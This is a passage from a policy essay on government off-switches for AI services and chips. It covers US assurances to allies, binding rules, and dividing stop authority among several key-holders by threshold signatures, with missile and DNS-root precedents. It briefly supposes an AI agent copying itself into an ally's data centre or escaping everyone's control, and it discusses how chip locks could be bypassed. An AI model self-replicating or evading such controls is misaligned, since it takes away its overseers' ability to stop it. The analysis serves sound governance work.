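The institutions behind the order are easier to weaken than its text. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the board that the order asks to review the complaints system, leaving the board without enough members to act. Chavez cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's dismissal of a regulator, as a sign that even a statute wouldn't be enough unless it also protected the people who decide complaints.

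Breaking a promise not to switch off AI services could carry a similar penalty. Europe's proposed cloud law would let the European Commission approve foreign providers for some sensitive public work if their governments couldn't disrupt the service. If Washington accepted binding limits to win that approval and then broke them, American companies would lose the contracts.

The International Center for Law and Economics' *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* argues that Europe could gain leverage another way, by removing legal barriers and building serious computing capacity at home so that each side depends on the other. The SWIFT dispute supports this, since Washington negotiated once Europe had something the United States needed. But mutual dependence takes years to build, and a country like Kenya has little prospect of it.

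### Assurances to the Emirates, India and Britain

The clearest American assurance of AI supply went to the United Arab Emirates. It began in 2024 with security terms between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, and grew into a partnership between the two governments with audits and joint oversight. The Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates kept to the security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad".

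Washington's promise covers chips but not AI models, and it is not a law. When Anthropic withdrew its models that June, customers in the Emirates lost access along with everyone else. Nobody has yet tested whether Washington would keep supplying chips during a serious dispute.

Chavez argues that breaking such a public promise without a compelling reason would be legal but would damage the government that broke it. The promise therefore protects better against misuse for small gains than against misuse by officials who panic. Suppose Washington would lose 30 units of trust and business by breaking it. Washington would then have no reason to cut off the Emirates to gain 10 units in a trade dispute, but it would still do so if officials believed they were preventing 200 units of harm.

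India received a vaguer assurance. An Indian official, S. Krishnan, raised the kill switch with American officials at a summit in June, while Anthropic's models were offline. He told Seth (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026) that they had assured India that technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Five days later, Indian government sources said that Washington still wanted restrictions before models spread widely, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

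Those two positions are compatible, because the assurance didn't cover technology that India didn't have yet. That is a serious gap when models improve every few months. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that controls who gets the next model can pressure a customer without taking away the current one.

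Britain's experience shows how quickly unwritten arrangements change. In September 2025, Britain agreed a technology deal covering AI with the United States. Washington reportedly suspended the deal that December over British rules on digital services and food, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff and Trade Framework Agreements with Europe*.

The following September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal helped British testers but gave them no more control over their access than before.

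### Renouncing, legislating and promising

These precedents differ most in what it would take to undo them.

| Form of restraint | Example | What it takes to undo | Could an AI version still allow a justified stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up the capability | GPS satellites without degradation | New hardware | No |
| Limiting it by statute | Sanctions law's exception for books and films | A new law | Yes, in the cases the law permits |
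| Agreement between governments | Limits on SWIFT data | Withdrawal, which risks losing the data | Yes, within the agreed terms |
| Executive order | Order 14086 | A president's signature | Yes |
| Informal assurance | American assurance to India | A change of mind | Yes |

Congress has limited the main sanctions law before, barring presidents since 1988 from using it to restrict trade in informational materials such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception to suspend Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban.

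A statute can stop a president from acting alone, though it can't stop Congress from repealing it. That would still be a great improvement for the hospital in Rotterdam, because repeal takes time and public debate, whereas the June order took effect the day it arrived. The statute would also have to let foreign customers go to court, because a right that only the American government could enforce would leave the hospital as dependent as before.

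An international agreement may be less secure than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) describes an unsettled legal debate over presidents' power to withdraw from trade agreements without Congress. Recent American trade deals are weaker still, because they are executive orders and "remain malleable", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Europe Has to Take On China to Save Free Trade* points out. An agreement on cutoffs would be safest if Congress also wrote its terms into law.

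### The case against binding rules

Opponents can argue that no list will anticipate the next emergency. For example, the June order concerned a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, not misconduct by an ally, so none of Chavez's reasons for cutting off a partner would have applied. His separate rule for restricting a model would have covered it, but a future danger might fit neither rule. For instance, an AI agent might copy itself into an ally's data centre without anyone being at fault.

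The rules could let officials use the switch for a reason not listed in them, but only for a few days unless a court or Congress agreed to a longer shutdown. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, and a shutdown ordered over a false alarm would expire automatically.

Allies can also leak technology. Smugglers have moved American chips to China through third countries, sometimes with the help of local companies. A company given 30 days' notice of a cutoff could use that time to hide its chips or copy a model. That risk is a good reason to let officials halt new deliveries immediately, but a much weaker reason to switch off a service that a hospital already uses, since the hospital can't smuggle a model it reaches only over the internet.

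Chavez's exception for essential services would be dangerous if it kept a hospital's AI system running while that system was attacking other computers. It would be safer to guarantee the service rather than the particular model, so that officials could stop the faulty model once the hospital had moved to an older one. If the attack were severe, they might have to stop it before then.

Governments may also resist binding themselves because an off-switch is useful in negotiations even when nobody uses it. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europe's fears are overblown because Washington could pressure its allies in ways that do less damage to its most profitable companies. If he is right, Washington would give up little by making a binding promise, and he argues that Washington should guarantee Europe access. Officials who still refuse presumably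 value the power more than Reiners does.

### What governments have agreed since July

The US government does not appear to have accepted binding limits on AI cutoffs since Chavez wrote. The most relevant new agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which came out of Pax Silica, an American-led group trying to build AI supply chains without China. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

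The members agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control, and proposed five working groups. Their declaration also supports "mutually beneficial access" to new technology. But the reported commitments are mainly about keeping technology from outsiders, and they include no rule on when one member may cut off another.

The day after Singapore signed on as a member, the American government began requiring licences for AI chip exports there. The government had a real smuggling problem to address, but membership did not exempt Singapore from the restriction.

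The EU didn't sign the declaration. Its member countries had objected to the vague definitions and to the risk that it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU had joined Pax Silica itself in June. Reiners reports that the EU's negotiator first asked for guarantees of access to American chips and models, but got none, not even informal ones.

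### Countries outside the circle

Even if Washington adopted all of Chavez's rules, countries it didn't trust would gain nothing from them. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". That criticism is expected from a rival's state newspaper, but it also fits Chavez's plan, which protects partners that Washington selects.

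The United States can reasonably give a rival fewer guarantees, since it can hardly promise to keep supplying an army it might have to fight. Customers in countries that are neither allies nor enemies are harder cases. The hospital in Nairobi would be protected only as long as Washington counted Kenya as a trusted partner. Officials who couldn't lawfully cut off a partner might be able to remove the country from the list of trusted partners first, so the rules would need to restrict removal as strictly as cutoffs.

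The International Criminal Court sits in the Netherlands, an American ally, and Washington's reasons for sanctioning it aren't on Chavez's list. But the court is not itself an ally, so the rules might not protect it at all.

Christakis's plan is more open, since any willing country could join. Its protection for humanitarian services need not depend on friendship with Washington. Governments could guarantee every civilian hospital a minimum, such as notice and time to move to another system, while keeping stronger guarantees for partners. This would also serve Washington's interests. Reiners warns that Europeans may find cheap Chinese open-weight models irresistible, and countries without any American assurance have even more reason to choose them.

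## Dividing the switch among several holders

A government that promises restraint still holds the whole switch. Some researchers would instead divide the switch so that no government or company could use it alone. The usual method is threshold authorisation, which requires a set number of key-holders, such as three of five, to agree before the switch works. This can make wrongful stops very rare without making missed stops common, but only if the holders decide independently.

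### Splitting a signing key

Whoever has the signing key for a chip's licences or stop commands controls the chip. Threshold authorisation splits this key, a secret number, into shares, one for each holder.

Suppose the secret is 7. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each of three holders gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A parabola takes three points to fix, so using one instead of a line would require three holders. Real systems use the same idea with far larger numbers.

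If the holders put the key back together to use it, the computer that does so briefly has the whole key, and a thief could steal it there. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report for the American standards agency NIST, describe a way round this. The holders never combine their shares, only the results they compute from them. A stop would then take five steps:

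1. Somebody proposes a stop and sends the exact command, with the evidence, to all five holders.
2. Each holder checks the evidence and confirms who sent the request.
3. Each holder that agrees uses its share to compute part of a signature.
4. A computer combines any three parts into one complete signature.
5. The chip checks the signature and stops.

A simpler design gives every holder its own complete key, and the chip counts the valid signatures. Separate signatures show who signed, which a combined signature normally doesn't, so it is easier to hold someone responsible for a wrongful stop. But replacing a holder means changing the list of keys in every chip. With a split key, the holders can instead create new shares of the same key and erase the old ones. Doing this regularly also makes any share stolen earlier useless.

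Official standards for this are still some way off. NIST published its call for proposals in January (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*) and hosted 24 preview talks in September and October.

### Why five keys can be no better than one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder has a 5% chance of backing a stop that the danger doesn't justify, and a 10% chance of being unavailable or unwilling when a stop is needed.

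If two holders must both agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to a stop, the chance of a wrongful stop is 0.25% (5% × 5%). But if each holder is independently available 90% of the time, a justified stop fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either holder's absence blocks it. Requiring any three of five holders to agree lowers both risks, since a wrongful stop then takes at least three mistakes and a missed stop takes at least three absences.

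| Who must agree | Wrongful stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three of five, all independent | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Three of five, but two always act together | 0.72% | 2.8% |
| Three of five, but three always act together | 5% | 10% |

The arrangement in the last row is as bad as having one holder. If three of the five holders always act together, they alone decide whether to stop the system. The holders' independence therefore matters more than the number of keys. Suppose Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each held a key. They are separate companies, but a single order from the US Commerce Department could bind all five.

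Holders can also make the same mistake without taking orders from anyone. In June, some of the officials who acted against Anthropic reportedly came to think that the document behind the alarm was misleading. Three governments that relied on that document would not have been three independent checks. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that one false report fools every holder, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is at least 0.5%, even with a hundred holders. Each holder needs its own technical staff who can test a model.

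The same problem arises if all five holders keep their shares in the same type of device, because one flaw could expose all five. Brandão and colleagues warn that a higher threshold doesn't necessarily improve security, partly because more shares give attackers more places to try.

### Missiles, warheads and the internet's root key

Britain and the United States divided control of 60 American Thor missiles stationed on British airfields from 1959 to 1963. The UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". British crews operated the missiles, and the Americans kept custody of the warheads. If the warheads had been stored at a separate base, readying the missiles would have taken up to 57 hours. The two air forces instead used a two-key system, which cut the time to 15 minutes. A British officer's key started the missile, and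 an American officer's key armed the warhead.

This was a two-of-two arrangement: a launch needed both governments' agreement, so either could prevent one. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, the MP Frank Beswick complained that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes only the Americans could decide. He was right that Britain couldn't launch the missiles without the Americans, but he overlooked the value of being able to refuse a launch.

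Britain later accepted a promise instead of a dual key. When American cruise missiles were due to arrive in 1983, the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, said a dual key could mean buying the missiles for many hundreds of millions of pounds and finding more than 1,000 people to operate them (Hansard, 1983). The government relied on an existing agreement to decide jointly with the United States. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wrote in a letter that such arrangements had "fully protected" the national interest (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). The promise was much cheaper than a dual key, but it would not have physically stopped an American commander from launching.

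Permissive action links are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The soldiers who guard the weapon therefore can't use it without the people who have the code. Militaries combine these locks with rules that require two people to act together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, cites the locks as a precedent for AI chips.

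A civilian example is the domain-name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with an address, and all of them depend on one root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, typically holds four ceremonies a year at which independent security experts from around the world help to use this key (ICANN's *Inside the Room*). Each of the two ceremony sites has seven such experts, and at least three must help to unlock the device that contains the key.

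The ceremonies work well partly because they are never urgent. On 12 August 2026, the participants signed the key for the quarter beginning on 1 October, with the following day as a backup (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). This left seven weeks to deal with any problem. One of the experts wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that a recent ceremony was the first in two years to follow the script exactly. During the pandemic, people attended remotely instead of gathering as usual, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. Signing continued, but someone watching by video has to trust the people in the room.

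### What happens when the holders can't agree

When the holders of a divided switch are deadlocked, the system either stops or keeps running by default, and the choice of default determines who suffers.

| Arrangement | If too few holders agree | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles | The missile can't launch | Whoever relies on it for defence |
| Permissive action link | The weapon stays locked | Whoever relies on it for defence |
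| Domain-name root | Existing signatures work until they expire, then checks fail | Internet users |
| AI chips that need a shared licence | The chips stop when their licences expire | The chips' owners and their customers |
| AI system that needs a joint order to stop | The system keeps running | People the system might harm |

The nuclear precedents are a poor guide here because everyone hopes a missile will stay on the ground, whereas a hospital's chips are useful only while they run.

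If three of the five holders must sign to renew a chip's licence, the two error rates in the invented example swap places. The chip stops wrongly when at least three holders are absent, which has a 0.86% chance. It keeps running wrongly when at least three holders mistakenly sign for a dangerous system, which has a 0.12% chance if each makes that mistake 5% of the time. The risk of a wrongful stop recurs at every renewal, so over a year it adds up to about 3.4% with four renewals and nearly 10% with monthly renewals. The solution is to sign well before the old licence expires, as ICANN does, so that an absent holder has time to return.

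Engineers prefer chips that stop unless licensed, because a chip's owner can block a stop command but can't forge a licence. This is a strong argument if the owner is a smuggler. But in a known data centre whose operator obeys the law, officials can deliver a joint order by ordinary means, and letting the system run by default protects customers better.

### Proposals for AI chips

Early proposals concerned starting AI training rather than stopping a service. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a "start switch", with chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making this part of an international agreement among the states that produce the most advanced chips, in which every party would have to approve each frontier training run. A deadlock over a new training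 run delays a product, which is much easier to bear than losing a service patients already rely on.

The most detailed plan is a three-part study from 2025 of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes a separate processor that would check what the AI chip does. The processor could also enforce rules about, for example, the size of training runs, and a group of states could control those rules.

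The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), works out how the group would vote. In the basic version, every state in a small group must sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after about three months, and chips without current rules lock down. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so no single state can force a lockdown by refusing to sign.

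With only three states, however, two could still threaten to withhold the extension from the third. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The study suggests that chips could report which rules they are using, although a state could claim to have lost the chips it was hiding.

Another version would let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. This protects subjects well, because a chip would stop only if every state refused. With five holders and the invented figures, the chance of all five refusing by accident is 1 in 100,000. But one mistaken signature would keep a dangerous system running, and the chance of at least one such mistake among the five is about 23%.

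The proposal that would help a hospital most is a "baseline ruleset", a limited set of uses that would continue even if the licence or the rules expired. States could approve a particular model in advance for reading scans, and a later deadlock couldn't take it away, but they also couldn't withdraw it if they discovered a fault. According to the study, baselines are technically very challenging, and early versions of the device will probably lack them.

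A shared switch also depends on its holders staying in the agreement. The study models two rival states for which staying is worth 1 unit and winning an AI race is worth 1.5, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the first state to leave can expect 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 units, multiplied by its chance of winning. It gains by leaving only if that chance is above 74%. If winning is worth 2 units, a 56% chance is enough, so the result depends heavily on how much winning is worth relative to staying, which nobody can measure.

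The model also suggests that a shared switch could be less stable than an agreement only to inspect each other's chips. A state that secretly learned to disable the locks on its own chips could then refuse to renew authorization for everyone else's. Under an inspection agreement, the others could respond immediately because their chips would be unrestricted.

### What exists so far

Most of this is still theoretical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual hardware modules", and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes research on licensing AI chips as "currently nascent". In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the chip security companies sell today still falls well short of what would withstand a hostile state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing.

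The closest prototype result is a demonstration, cited by Petrie and colleagues, in which existing security hardware let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer couldn't see the test. Key-holders could use this method to check a suspected danger for themselves, but the demonstration doesn't show that several of them could share control of a chip.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that would be harder to defeat. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits, each of which would separately check for a licence before letting its part of the chip work. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up only about 0.5% of a leading AI chip.

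Petrie recommends that the signing key require several parties' approval to use, as a defence against theft, but does not specify who they should be. He also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. In a three-of-five scheme without backups, losing three shares would have the same effect. Backing up the shares reduces that risk but creates more copies that could be stolen.

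### Slow decisions, vetoes and ways round the lock

Critics can object that three governments will never agree as fast as one company can act. OpenAI can halt a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, and it would make no sense to wait for a vote while an AI agent attacked a hospital. The Thor missiles show that shared control can work quickly when both key-holders are on duty in the same place, but those key-holders had far less to decide than officials who must judge whether an AI system is dangerous.

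It is better to let any one of five holders order a short pause and require three to prolong it. Suppose a lasting wrongful stop does 100 units of harm, a wrongful one-day pause does 5, and each holder has a 5% chance of ordering a stop wrongly. A single holder with full power then causes an average of 5 units of harm. If any of the five can order a pause, the chance of a wrongful one rises to about 23%, but the average harm is only about 1.1 units, plus 0.1 for wrongful stops that three holders prolong. The rules would have to prevent a holder from ordering a new pause each day on the same evidence.

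This arrangement would have suited the June emergency. Officials could have taken Fable 5 offline at once, but they would have had to persuade holders outside the administration to keep it offline for 18 days.

The second objection is that a government accused of running a dangerous system may hold a key. If every holder must agree, that government can block the shutdown by refusing. Under a three-of-five rule, it can't block the shutdown alone, because the other four holders can still supply three keys. With the invented figures, those four would fail to supply three keys about 5% of the time, compared with 0.86% if all five holders were willing to consider a shutdown.

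Powerful states might not join on those terms. According to the 2025 study, major states would likely insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine against them. A scheme that included both the United States and China would therefore probably give each a veto. It could still act against a criminal group or an AI agent that had escaped everyone's control, but not against either government's own project.

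The most serious objection is that a supplier may be able to bypass the lock. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so it could issue an update that ignored the key-holders or gave someone else a second switch. Petrie and colleagues propose to prevent this by requiring the same group of states to sign every update, and by publishing the design so that outsiders could inspect it. Petrie's later design builds the check into the circuits, where no update can change it. However, waiting for several governments to sign would delay urgent security fixes, and nobody could repair a mistake in the circuits after the chip left the factory.

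Neither remedy affects the other layers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer no matter how many signatures the chips require, and a government can order it to do so. The developer could require three of its executives, in different countries, to approve cutting off any hospital. That would protect the hospital from a careless employee or a stolen password, but not from the company itself, which could change the rule.

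### A key for the subject

The subject could hold one of the keys, as Britain did with the Thor missiles. That gave Britain a veto over launches, which was reasonable because a launch from British soil would have made Britain a target. A veto makes much less sense for a company whose AI agents are attacking others, because the company could refuse to stop them while the victims bear the damage.

Giving the subject one of the five keys, while still requiring three for a stop, is also a poor trade-off. If the subject never agrees to a stop, three keys must come from the other four holders, which reduces wrongful stops from 0.12% to 0.05% but raises missed stops from 0.86% to about 5%.

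Adding a sixth key for the subject while still requiring only three works better. A subject that always refuses then changes nothing, because the other five decide as they did before. A subject that sees the danger can take the place of an absent holder. If it is as willing to act as the others, missed stops fall to 0.13%. This assumes the subject keeps its key safe, since a thief who stole it would need only two more.

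With the sixth key, the subject would receive every stop request and the evidence for it, but couldn't block the stop. It could point out that patients were waiting, ask for an hour to switch to an older model, or tell a court that the evidence was false. Under the June order, Anthropic's customers had no such opportunity.

Thousands of hospitals can't each hold a key to the same switch, so someone would have to represent them. The 2025 study suggests that smaller states could share a key as a bloc. The European Union could hold one for the hospital in Rotterdam, and a group of African states could hold one for the hospital in Nairobi. Each hospital would then have some protection against Washington, but it would still need a way to hold its own representative to account.
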